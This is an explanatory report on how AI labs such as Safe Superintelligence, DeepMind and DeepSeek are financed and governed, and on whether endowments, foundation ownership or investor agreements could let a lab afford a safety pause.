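Investors were mainly paying for Sutskever, according to the Wall Street Journal report that JNS relayed. He had told associates that he was not repeating OpenAI's methods and had found a "different mountain to climb". James Cham of Bloomberg Beta, a venture firm that has not invested, called the company "super-high risk" but thought a backer might end up being part of something that changed the world.

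SSI has not published the terms of its shares. Start-up investors normally buy preferred shares, which repay them before the founders if the company is sold, and there is no sign that SSI's investors agreed to a profit cap or other unusual terms. If they did not, they hold standard venture shares in a company with no income, and the shares are worth a great deal only if SSI reaches its goal or comes close enough that someone else wants to buy it.

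The price can still make sense. The chance of success that an investor needs is roughly:

chance needed = (valuation paid × growth required) ÷ value if it succeeds

An investor who bought at $32 billion and wants a return of 20% a year for seven years needs the stake to grow about 3.6 times. If success would make SSI worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value when it listed, SSI needs about an 8% chance of success to justify the investment. That chance would have to be higher if SSI later sold new shares to pay for computing power, and about 15% if those shares halved the investor's portion. An investor could believe either figure without much optimism about any one lab, and investors have made similar bets elsewhere. Singh, citing The Economist, counted 29 research-led labs founded over two years that had raised $23 billion in total, and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial.

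Revenue would add little to this calculation, so investors can do without it. But at a required return of 20% a year, each year of delay cuts the present value of the prize by a sixth, or more than $5 billion on a company worth $32 billion. Nobody reports that loss in quarterly accounts, and SSI's shares have no daily price, so it would appear only when the company next raised money.

Venture funds also have to return their investors' money, typically after about ten years. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever guessed that AI able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. An ordinary fund that bought shares in 2024 would want its money out by about 2034. Funds can extend their terms or sell their stakes to somebody else. But if the later part of Sutskever's range is right, the investors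 who accepted a company with no product will start asking for one, or for a sale, well before the research is finished.

### Is SSI's research budget really comparable?

SSI earns nothing while rival labs earn billions, but Sutskever told Patel that the gap in resources for research was much smaller than the fundraising totals suggested. SSI had raised $3 billion and its rivals far more, though he said they used a lot of their computing power for inference, the work of running finished models for customers. Companies with products also have to pay engineers and salespeople and spend part of their research on product features.

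Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever did not dispute the figure, but answered that the larger labs split their training compute among many projects and kinds of data.

Anthropic's accounts for 2026 suggest that a large gap remains after Sutskever's subtraction. The company spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of the year. Its computing costs in the third quarter were roughly $9.5 billion, so if that split still held, it spent more than $6 billion in three months on training, research and its own use of Claude, about twice what SSI had raised in two years. Some of that spending is really product work, as Sutskever argues. But if only a quarter of it were comparable to SSI's research, Anthropic would still be spending about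 $6 billion a year on such research. Before Nvidia invested, SSI could have averaged at most $1.5 billion a year, and only by spending all its money on computing power.

OpenAI has not published a research budget for 2026, but its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it raised $122 billion in March (Financial Express, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, 2026). That round was about 15 times SSI's total funding to date.

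Sutskever's other, better argument was that a lab trying something different does not need the largest computer to find out whether it works. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that he helped create and that began the current boom, used two graphics chips. The 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64 chips each, which he put at about two of today's. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A lab with 50 promising ideas and a modest computer may not be able to tell which of them will work at larger scales.

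Sutskever also conceded that much more compute helps a lab that wants to build the best system, especially when everyone is using the same methods. SSI now seems to have reached the stage where it needs that compute. In SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), he said that the company had research "worthy of scaling up" and needed a big Nvidia computer to do it. The partnership gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform, and is meant to increase its compute tenfold. SSI expects this to take 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). The argument from small experiments explains how SSI could do useful research on $3 billion, but it explains much less about how the company will compete once it is scaling up. Rivals can buy the same hardware,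 and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, plans to expand on Vera Rubin towards gigawatts of capacity (NVIDIA, 2026).

### How long SSI could pause

SSI has no revenue, so its runway is its cash divided by its fixed annual costs. The company does not publish accounts, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose it has $6 billion left, employs 50 people at an average cost of $2 million each a year, and has contracts for $2.9 billion of computing power a year. If it must pay for the computing whether or not it trains anything, the money lasts two years. If it can cancel all the computing, it spends only $100 million a year on staff and the money lasts 60 years.

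No lab with customers could hope for the second result. A year's pause would cost Anthropic about $60 billion. SSI could return its chips and keep every researcher without letting any customers down, so the cost of a pause for a small lab without a product depends almost entirely on the terms of its computing contract.

Neither company has published those terms. Sutskever called Vera Rubin "our big bet", which suggests a large commitment. If SSI rents the hardware under a take-or-pay contract, the July deal may have shortened the pause it could afford, even though it added $5 billion in cash. If SSI buys the chips outright, it will spend most of the money before any pause begins, but afterwards it would owe little more than electricity and upkeep.

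### Customers, investors and rivals

SSI's business model insulates it from commercial pressure because it has no users who will leave for a better model, no partners waiting for a release and no sales staff whose pay depends on one. If SSI paused, it would therefore avoid a large part of the losses that Anthropic would face.

SSI has no revenue, so it depends on investors who expect a return, and it has to raise more when its cash runs low. DeepSeek, by contrast, has a parent company to fund it. SSI's next investors will have no sales to judge, so they will judge its research. Nvidia invested only after getting what the two companies called "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded work. The need to show results gives SSI a reason to hurry before each funding round, and a long pause just before one would make it much harder to raise money. While the cash lasts, though, SSI may be freer than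 any company that reports to shareholders every quarter.

In August 2026, Globes reported an estimate that several investors were already pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Globes did not say whose estimate this was, so the claim is weak, though such pressure would not be surprising after two years of silence.

Nvidia's position is more awkward than a venture fund's because it is also the supplier. Inc. Russia noted that the complaint about circular investment applies here too, and Globes thought Nvidia would probably get its money back through sales of graphics chips. An ordinary shareholder wants SSI to succeed and might accept a delay that made success more likely. Nvidia earns money whenever SSI expands its computing, whether or not the research works, and loses orders if SSI stops. Globes also lists Google's parent, Alphabet, among the investors, so one of SSI's owners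 may be a direct competitor.

SSI's financing model doesn't protect it from competition, and may leave it more exposed than other labs. A lab with products still has a business if it comes second, but if a rival reached superintelligence first, SSI would have spent billions on an idea that somebody else was already selling. Sutskever expects a gentler outcome, in which several companies build such systems at roughly the same time and then specialise in different work. He also told Patel that the first company to release a human-like learner would show everyone else that "something different is possible", and that they would then try to work out how. If he is right, SSI could survive coming second, but any lead it gained would be short, and rivals could close much of it during a pause. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to its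 *People must remain in control of the future*. SSI would lose no sales by pausing, but it would lose time, and its investors have paid mostly for a research lead.

### Who could order a stop

SSI does not appear to have published who holds its voting rights, who sits on its board, whether its directors have any duty beyond the usual one to shareholders, or what would make it stop training. If it is a Delaware company, as most American start-ups are, anyone could request its certificate of incorporation from the state, as a blogger did with Anthropic's. The certificate would show the share classes and their voting rights, but not the side agreements that often give investors vetoes.

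The best evidence about who controls SSI is its refusal to sell to Meta, which tried to buy it in 2025 while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. "I said no," Sutskever told Patel, adding that his co-founder "in some sense said yes". The co-founder was Gross, then SSI's chief executive, who left for Meta and was replaced by Sutskever. This suggests that Sutskever could block a sale alone, but the investors, who were putting in $2 billion at that valuation, may have been content to keep their shares, so the refusal does not prove that he has a majority of the votes.

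Gross's departure also exposed a weakness in paying people with shares they cannot sell. Sutskever explained the move by saying that Gross gained "a lot of near-term liquidity", meaning cash. A competitor with revenue can offer cash at any time, but SSI can match it only by spending investors' money. Sutskever stressed that nobody else from SSI went to Meta. The company has since grown from about 20 employees to more than 50, so it has not struggled to hire. The temptation to leave would be greater in a pause, because researchers who had joined to build superintelligence would be waiting while competitors built it.

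Any decision to pause SSI's work would probably fall to Sutskever. He has thought about the danger for longer than most chief executives. He told Patel that it would help if the power of the strongest superintelligence were "somehow capped", though he was not sure how to do it, and that he hoped the builders of such systems would reach some agreement. Neither remark commits SSI to anything. At OpenAI he changed sides within days of voting to dismiss Altman. He might be firmer at his own company, where he chose the staff and the investors. But no outsider has the right to hold SSI to its founding statement, whereas the attorneys general can at least take OpenAI to court.

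### The first model

According to JNS, SSI was still saying in 2025 that it would release nothing before superintelligence. By November of that year Sutskever was less sure. Asked whether the plan was still to go straight to superintelligence, he said "Maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time, and because it would be valuable for people to see the best AI out in the world. Essays about powerful AI persuade few people, he said, and a demonstration is very different. He had also come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance.

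Patel argued for early release on safety grounds. He said that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became reliable because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and that he could think of no technology that engineers had made safe mainly by thinking beforehand. Sutskever replied that even a lab going straight for superintelligence would release it in stages, so the question was only what to release first. This narrows the disagreement, but a first release that is already superhuman leaves much less room for the failures Patel wants people to learn from.

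Investors who want a product would also welcome SSI changing its plan and releasing a model early. If it does, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it acted on Sutskever's argument about public understanding or because it needed money.

Rumours of such a release spread in August 2026. Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. Later in August, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, said he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). He did not name it, but readers guessed that it was SSI's, partly because his firm is an investor and partly because of another unverified rumour that a smaller lab had made a breakthrough in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training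 ends. Both men's firms own SSI shares, which would gain value from such excitement, and SSI said nothing.

SSI released nothing in August. In late October, Singh still described SSI by its goal and funding without mentioning a model, and the company does not seem to have published any research. A product could make SSI less dependent on its investors, because revenue would cover some of its costs, but customers would also expect the next version.

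## Patient owners and endowments: DeepMind, DeepSeek and foundation-owned companies

SSI will have to persuade investors to fund it again when its cash runs low. A lab with one rich, patient owner avoids that problem. Google has funded its London lab DeepMind since 2014, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek ran for about three years on money from its founder's hedge fund. Some industrial companies belong to foundations that do not intend to sell them. A lab with a large enough endowment could cover its costs with investment income and would not depend on any owner's goodwill.

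### DeepMind's bargain with Google

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843. Hassabis did not have to sell, because he had cash and a plan to fund research by designing games, but he wanted Google's money and computing power. He spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that he hoped would let him keep control.

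One result was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any AGI technology DeepMind created, so Google could not take over that technology on its own. Another source said all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. Neither company had published the agreement or the names of the board's members.

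As Hodson's source described it, the agreement covered a technology that did not yet exist. It did not protect DeepMind's existing projects. In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind's health division, which made software for British hospitals, and the hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's products. DeepMind said the hospitals' contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals consented. The division had an independent review panel, but the panel's members lacked the powers of company directors, and one had already resigned because he doubted that the panel provided genuine oversight.

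DeepMind also could not have supported itself. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. Its loss reached £477 million, or about $660 million, in 2019. It had no outside investors and no deadline for making a profit, but it depended on a single funder every year. Google's finance chief, Ruth Porat, had already halted the expansion of Google Fiber, an internet service that would have taken decades to earn back its costs, and AI researchers wondered whether DeepMind would be next. According to Hodson, Hassabis's main leverage was that many employees were more loyal to him than to Google and might leave for a competitor if Google pushed him out.

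### Why the autonomy talks failed

DeepMind's managers spent years trying to turn this informal independence into a legal structure, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Olson wrote that the founders wanted, among other ideas, a legal form used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. In his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman described the plan as a "global interest company", with independent trustees alongside the directors who ran the business. Olson wrote in her book *Supremacy* (2024) that DeepMind and Google had discussed $15 billion of funding from Google over ten years.

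The $15 billion would have come to $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019. At the 2019 rate of loss, it would have lasted more than 22 years, so an independent DeepMind could have afforded a long pause. But costs in the industry have risen so quickly that the same money would cover only three months of Anthropic's running costs in late 2026.

In late April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. Google had decided that nonprofit status made no sense given how much it had already put into DeepMind, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). A review board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's research and its uses. DeepMind said that it had explored different structures with Alphabet over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

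Google's stated reason is weaker than it sounds, because Google had already spent the money whichever structure it chose. A better reason to refuse was that it would have had to promise billions of dollars to a lab whose most valuable discovery it might not be allowed to use. A charitable donor could accept that, but the directors of a listed company would struggle to explain it to shareholders. Google was patient with DeepMind's losses because it expected to own the results, and the founders were asking it to keep paying without that expectation.

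The founders had also asked for independence too late. Google needed their agreement before the sale, and they obtained the contract on AGI. Afterwards Google owned all the shares, so the founders could offer only a promise to stay. Anthropic wrote its trust into its charter while it was still raising money, when investors who disliked the trust could decline to buy.

### How long Google's patience lasted

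In early 2026, Hassabis was still describing the benefits of Google's money. When he was asked at the Davos conference whether he felt pushed to earn money through advertising, he said, "We don't feel any immediate pressure". Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) contrasted DeepMind's position with that of OpenAI, which was testing advertisements while projecting a $14 billion loss for the year. Google was also borrowing a smaller share of the cost of its AI expansion than the other big cloud companies, so lenders had less influence over it.

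This freedom probably did make DeepMind slower to sell its work. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow rules against harmful answers, but kept it as a research project. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. Google declared an internal emergency, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to build the Gemini models. Hassabis had urged caution in releasing such systems, so DeepMind may have held Sparrow back out of restraint, though the chatbot's limited quality could also explain the delay. In either case, Google stopped being patient when a competitor threatened its main business, and its investors did not have to intervene.

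In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded him in running the lab, is a Google senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Pichai telling staff that "we have to accelerate all this work", and Kavukcuoglu called for "absolute intention and velocity". *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the change would break down the firewall between DeepMind and its parent. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

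By then Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, but restraint does not appear to have been the reason. Company sources told Axios that low morale was partly to blame, and nobody seems to have cited safety. The lab had also lost senior researchers, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis and left for Anthropic. Some engineers Nolan spoke to blamed the departures partly on colleagues who wanted shares in rival labs before those labs went public. Google can afford almost any salary, but it cannot offer shares in a company that is about to go public.

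Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, left at the same time to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google will invest in it and supply its cloud computing. So Google is willing to pay for research at a company it does not control when the sums are small and its products do not depend on the lab.

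### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund he had co-founded that used AI to trade shares. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips before the United States restricted their export to China. In 2023 Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that venture capital firms wanted products and a quick way to sell their stakes, which did not suit a company that put research first. A year later he said that the chip restrictions were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been.

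A hedge fund can pay for a lab out of its fees. Suppose a fund manages $8 billion, roughly High-Flyer's reported size in early 2025, and charges 1% a year plus a fifth of any gains. In a year when its investments rise 30%, it earns $560 million before paying its own staff, with $80 million from the first fee and $480 million from the second. In a year with no gains, it earns only $80 million. A lab with this kind of owner doesn't have to satisfy venture investors, but its budget depends on the stock market.

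DeepSeek used its freedom to do basic research, publish its methods and give away its models, but there is no public sign that it used that freedom for restraint. It did delay a successor to R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, but The Information reported that Liang was unhappy with the model's performance, and the Financial Times reported trouble training it on Chinese chips. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone can download and run them. If it discovered a danger after a release, pausing would not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

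DeepSeek's patient owner may even make restraint more expensive for other labs. In 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4 Pro model permanent, which left the model about 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input text and 35 times cheaper for output text, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). An owner who doesn't need profits can keep prices low for years. If a lab that charges much more stops improving its models, its customers can switch to the cheaper alternative.

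### DeepSeek takes outside money

In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, in its first outside round, at a valuation above $50 billion. The hedge fund in the example above would need 13 good years to earn that much. In April DeepSeek had reportedly planned to raise at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026) described the deal as a reversal of Liang's policy of refusing outside capital.

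The terms give investors very little power. Most had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages and that holds the DeepSeek shares. These investors have no votes and cannot sell for five years. Liang invested about $3 billion himself, the largest contribution, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* (2026). These details come from unnamed people. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* (2026) noted that Reuters could not independently verify them and that DeepSeek did not comment.

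Liang held nearly 90% of DeepSeek before the round. If the $50 billion valuation includes the new money, the new shares make up about 15% of the company, and Liang would hold about 83% after his purchase. He also controls the votes of the other investors in the partnership. Anthropic's founders, by comparison, own about 9% of their company and have to win a vote among themselves.

The one exception is a government-backed investment fund, which bought about $150 million of shares directly, kept its voting rights and, according to The Paypers, can sell at any time. At a $50 billion valuation its stake is about 0.3%, so it could not win a vote. But the state can influence a Chinese AI company without owning shares. DeepSeek has supported the government's goal of technological self-sufficiency by helping Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers run powerful models, and officials who wanted the company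 to continue would have many other ways to press it.

The five-year lock-up protects DeepSeek unusually well against impatient investors. A venture fund that dislikes a pause at SSI could try to sell its stake, and others would see from the lower price that confidence had fallen. DeepSeek's investors can't sell until 2031. They can still complain, and Mint reported that some had pushed the company to find more ways to charge users. DeepSeek was enlarging its teams working on AI agents, which could bring in revenue. The investors could also refuse to join a later round, though Liang has shown that he can supply two-fifths of a round himself.

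If Liang wanted to pause, almost nobody could overrule him. But he has told investors that he puts AGI ahead of short-term profit. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he repeatedly made this commitment in May. A founder who is free to ignore profit can use that freedom to go faster, and DeepSeek is the clearest evidence that removing investor pressure does not make a founder want to slow down.

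### Companies that belong to foundations

A wealthy founder can change his mind, sell or die, and a parent company can appoint a new chief executive. Several European companies have tried to make patient ownership permanent by giving control to what economists call an industrial foundation, which has no owners and can continue indefinitely. Patagonia, the American clothing company, uses a purpose trust in a similar way.

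| Company | Who holds the economic rights | Who holds the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (Danish drugmaker) | Its foundation has about 28%, and public shareholders have most of the rest | The foundation has about 77% |
| Carlsberg (Danish brewer) | Its foundation has about 30%, and public shareholders have most of the rest | The foundation has about three-quarters |
| Bosch (German engineering group) | A charitable foundation has about 94% | A separate trust, whose members include former Bosch executives, has about 93% |
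| Patagonia | A nonprofit, the Holdfast Collective, has 98% | The Patagonia Purpose Trust has all of them |

Bosch and Patagonia separate economic rights from voting rights almost completely, as Anthropic does with its Class T share. Yvon Chouinard, Patagonia's founder, and his family gave the company away in 2022, when it was worth about $3 billion. He had considered taking it public but thought even well-intentioned public companies face too much pressure for short-term gains. The profits Patagonia does not reinvest, roughly $100 million a year, now go to environmental causes. The family could do this because it owned all the shares and the company did not need outside capital to grow.

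Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied industrial foundations since the 1990s, mostly in Denmark, where they control many of the largest companies. Economists had expected such companies to do badly, because nobody who controls them gets richer when they do well. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared companies listed in Copenhagen and found that the foundation-owned ones performed at least as well as the others. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, found that foundation-owned companies change owners and managers less often, carry less debt and live longer. An often-quoted figure from the Danish research is that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

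Part of that gap probably reflects which companies end up with foundations. Founders rarely give away a young business, so most foundation-owned companies have already survived the years in which most failures happen. This objection applies less to the comparison on debt, because an owner who cannot sell has a reason to avoid bankruptcy. Low debt would help a lab survive a pause, but the leading labs have done the opposite by signing long-term contracts for computing power.

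In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that those whose leadership was more separate from the foundation's tended to perform better financially. This is a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to keep the two apart. Still, most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in this respect it resembles the weaker group.

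These studies measure profit, debt, management changes and survival, not restraint. A company can do well on all of them without giving up a profitable product for the public's safety. The foundations' purposes may even conflict with a pause. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, exists partly to provide a stable basis for the companies it controls. Under that purpose, its directors could accept years of low profits but would find it hard to justify a pause that might ruin the company.

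### Would foundation ownership work for an AI lab?

Foundation-owned companies mostly fund their growth from profits, because selling shares dilutes the foundation and borrowing puts the company at risk. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own more than half of the brewer's capital until 2007, when the foundation lowered the minimum to a quarter, as long as it kept most of the votes. In 2008 Carlsberg needed more than its profits to pay for its part of the takeover of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle, and it raised about 30 billion kroner from shareholders to help cover it. The foundation kept control but gave up much of its claim to the profits.

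Novo Nordisk needs more capital than most foundation-owned companies. It spent about $7 billion on factories and equipment in 2024. That December, its foundation's holding company bought Catalent, a contract manufacturer, for $16.5 billion and passed three of Catalent's factories on to Novo Nordisk. Few owners could help a subsidiary on that scale. But Anthropic owes $70.7 billion on its computing contracts and leases in a single year, about ten times what Novo Nordisk spent on factories and equipment in 2024. Novo Nordisk also paid for most of its expansion with profits from diabetes and obesity drugs, while OpenAI is still losing money.

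A lab could copy Carlsberg by keeping the votes with a foundation while outsiders supply the capital, which is roughly what OpenAI has done. The foundation's share of the company then shrinks with every large funding round. The foundation keeps its votes, but investors can still refuse to buy more shares, so the arrangement protects a lab less when it needs to raise money.

Novo Nordisk also shows how a patient owner reacts to losing ground. The American drugmaker Eli Lilly overtook it in obesity drugs, and Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value from their 2024 peak. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive would step down, after the foundation had asked for a faster change of leadership. The new chief executive cut 9,000 jobs. In October the foundation and the board disagreed about how quickly to replace directors, and the chair and six other directors announced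 they would leave. The foundation had held its shares through decades of gains and losses and had no need to sell, but it would not wait while a rival took the market. A lab that paused while its competitors continued would be asking its foundation to accept a similar loss deliberately.

### How large an endowment would have to be

An endowment is a fund that pays out part of its value each year and reinvests the rest. American private foundations must generally distribute about 5% of their assets a year. A fund that earns 7% when prices rise by 2% can pay out 5% indefinitely without losing value in real terms. The size needed to cover a given cost is:

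endowment needed = yearly cost ÷ yearly payout rate

Anthropic's running costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $15 billion, an annual rate of $60 billion. An endowment paying out 5% a year would need $1.2 trillion to cover them. That is about 21 times the size of Harvard's endowment, the largest of any university at about $57 billion. It is also four-fifths of what Anthropic was worth when it listed, so a donor able to give that much could come close to buying the company.

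This calculation assumes that costs rise only with inflation. If they grow faster, the formula becomes:

endowment needed = yearly cost ÷ (yearly return − yearly growth in costs)

With a 7% return and costs growing 5% a year, the same lab would need an endowment of $60 billion ÷ 0.02 = $3 trillion. No endowment is large enough if costs grow faster than the fund earns, and AI labs' costs have been growing many times faster than any fund's returns. An endowment can therefore sustain a lab at a fixed size but cannot keep it at the frontier.

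A fund that only has to cover a pause, though, can spend its capital as well as its income. If the fund earns 5%, it would need about $112 billion to cover those costs for two years and about $260 billion for five. Anthropic held $249.5 billion after its listing, which would cover the two years and nearly all of the five without any revenue. A lab that only wants to afford a pause of a few years should therefore save a reserve instead of an endowment. For a two-year pause, the reserve would be about a tenth of the size.

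### Why the OpenAI Foundation's stake is a poor endowment

The OpenAI Foundation is the closest thing any lab has to an endowment. Its stake from the recapitalisation was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. A 5% annual payout on that would be $6.5 billion, enough to cover less than six weeks of costs at Anthropic's level. At the March 2026 valuation of about $190 billion, the payout would be $9.5 billion, or about eight weeks of costs. The Foundation also has other plans for the money. When the recapitalisation closed, it announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's risks.

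The stake also consists of shares in the company that would be pausing. OpenAI is losing money and cannot afford to pay dividends, so the Foundation can raise cash only by selling shares or borrowing against them. If it sold a twentieth of its remaining stake each year and OpenAI issued no new shares, the stake would take about 29 years to fall from 22% of the company to 5%, the level at which the Foundation's control would be at risk.

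The Foundation's stake could lose value just when the money is needed. If a pause cut OpenAI's value by 40%, a $130 billion stake would fall to $78 billion, and a 5% payout would fall from $6.5 billion to $3.9 billion. To keep raising $6.5 billion a year, the Foundation would have to sell more than 8% of its shares annually at the reduced price, and it might struggle to find buyers for shares in a lab that had just stopped developing new models.

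The Foundation could reduce this risk by selling some shares in advance and buying government bonds and other companies' stock. If it had moved half of the $130 billion, the same 40% fall would leave it with $104 billion and a payout of $5.2 billion. A smaller holding would also make it easier for its directors to order a delay, because each fall in OpenAI's price would cost the Foundation half as much. But in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI could not find enough buyers for $30 billion of new shares. A $65 billion sale by the Foundation would have competed for the same investors, and both sellers would probably have had to accept a lower price.

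Charity law is another obstacle. American charities may not spend money mainly for the benefit of private shareholders, and other investors own more than three-quarters of OpenAI. If the Foundation paid the company's bills through a pause, most of the value this saved would belong to those investors. The Foundation might defend the payments as the cheapest way to keep a dangerous model off the market, or it could insist on shares in return. An unconditional grant would be hard to justify to the attorneys general.

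### What a smaller endowment could pay for

An endowment could pay for something cheaper than a whole frontier lab. The calculations below assume, as in the SSI example, that each employee costs $2 million a year. That is high for most research bodies but realistic for people the leading labs want to hire.

| What the endowment pays for | Yearly cost | Endowment needed at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its late 2026 running costs | $60 billion | $1.2 trillion |
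| Anthropic's wages and other costs outside computing | $20 billion | $400 billion |
| Upkeep of a paused lab: 2,000 people and $2 billion of computing | $6 billion | $120 billion |
| A safety institute: 500 people and $1 billion of computing | $2 billion | $40 billion |

A safety institute is the easiest of these to pay for. The OpenAI Foundation could afford it with less than a quarter of its stake at the March valuation, and the grant would raise few legal problems because the institute would have no shareholders. An institute that owned its money would also be more secure than DeepMind was, since Google had to approve DeepMind's budget every year. Its researchers could publish bad news about a model without risking their salaries.

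Such an institute might make a pause shorter, though it would not give any lab the means to pause. If a lab stops because its safeguards are not ready, the length of the pause depends on how fast somebody can build them. Work done in advance would save time, and each year costs tens of billions of dollars. To do useful work, the institute would need access to the most capable models, which only the labs can grant. It would also compete with the labs for researchers, and its endowment income would not rise when researchers' pay does.

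Paying for the upkeep of a paused lab comes closer to financing restraint itself. A lab that has stopped training still has to protect its models from theft and keep the staff who understand them. It can also serve existing customers, whose payments would cover some of the cost. With $6 billion a year from outside, it could promise to keep paying 2,000 employees throughout the pause, which might persuade many of them to stay. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is large enough on paper to provide this money, but the Foundation would have to convert most of it into other assets before the pause began.

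The figure for upkeep leaves out the contracts for computing power, and no realistic endowment could pay for those as well. A lab that wanted to live on its endowment would have to cancel the contracts, renegotiate them or never sign them. Patagonia's owners could give it to a trust because it owed outsiders very little, and a lab hoping to follow it would need to make that choice before trying to build the largest models.

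## Agreements in which investors give up the right to demand more scaling

A lab that has raised billions doesn't have the freedom that Patagonia's owners had, but it can ask new investors to accept limits on their power when they buy in. Start-up investors often give up rights to close a deal, and a lab's investors could likewise promise not to use theirs to block a safety pause.

### What an investor can do to a lab that slows down

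| An investor could | Can a contract prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Vote to replace the directors | Yes. The lab can sell shares without votes, or the investor can promise how to vote |
| Sue the directors over the pause | Partly. The investor can promise not to sue over a defined event, but keeps the right to sue over deliberate wrongdoing |
| Use a veto, for example over new borrowing | Yes. The veto comes from a contract, so the same contract can make an exception for a pause |
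| Withhold a tranche | Yes, if a pause moves the deadline for the milestone |
| Call in a loan, or refuse to turn it into shares | Mostly. A lender can agree that a pause is not a default, but will rarely give up its rights if the lab stops paying |
| Decline to invest in the next round | No, except for money the investor has already promised |

Voting rights are the simplest investor power to remove. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets a company issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. Anthropic issued non-voting Class N shares, which Amazon and Google hold.

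Start-up investors commonly negotiate a right to veto new share issues, large debts or a sale of the company. They seldom have a say over whether to stop training a model, but a lab that had to borrow or sell shares to survive a pause could need their approval.

### The protection directors already have

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors have some protection even if investors promise nothing. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors who weigh profit against the public benefit meet their duty to shareholders if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A six-month delay supported by worrying test results would almost certainly meet this standard.

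Keeping a written record of the danger helps a board meet the condition that directors be informed. Whether they are disinterested is harder to judge. Owning the company's stock creates no more of a conflict than it would in an ordinary corporation, but a director with a large stake in a rival lab might lose the protection, because the rival would gain from the pause.

The same provisions protect directors who refuse to pause, because only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the board balanced competing interests. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of about $850 billion, that is $17 billion of stock. Microsoft, which held roughly 27% after the recapitalisation, could sue alone, but most other holders would have to sue jointly with others.

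For a listed company, the threshold for suing directors is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. When Anthropic listed, 2% of its shares were worth about $30 billion, so going public lowered the threshold about 15,000-fold, to about 24,100 shares at the offering price. The lower threshold also helps shareholders who think the company is moving too fast, since they can sue directors for giving the public benefit too little weight.

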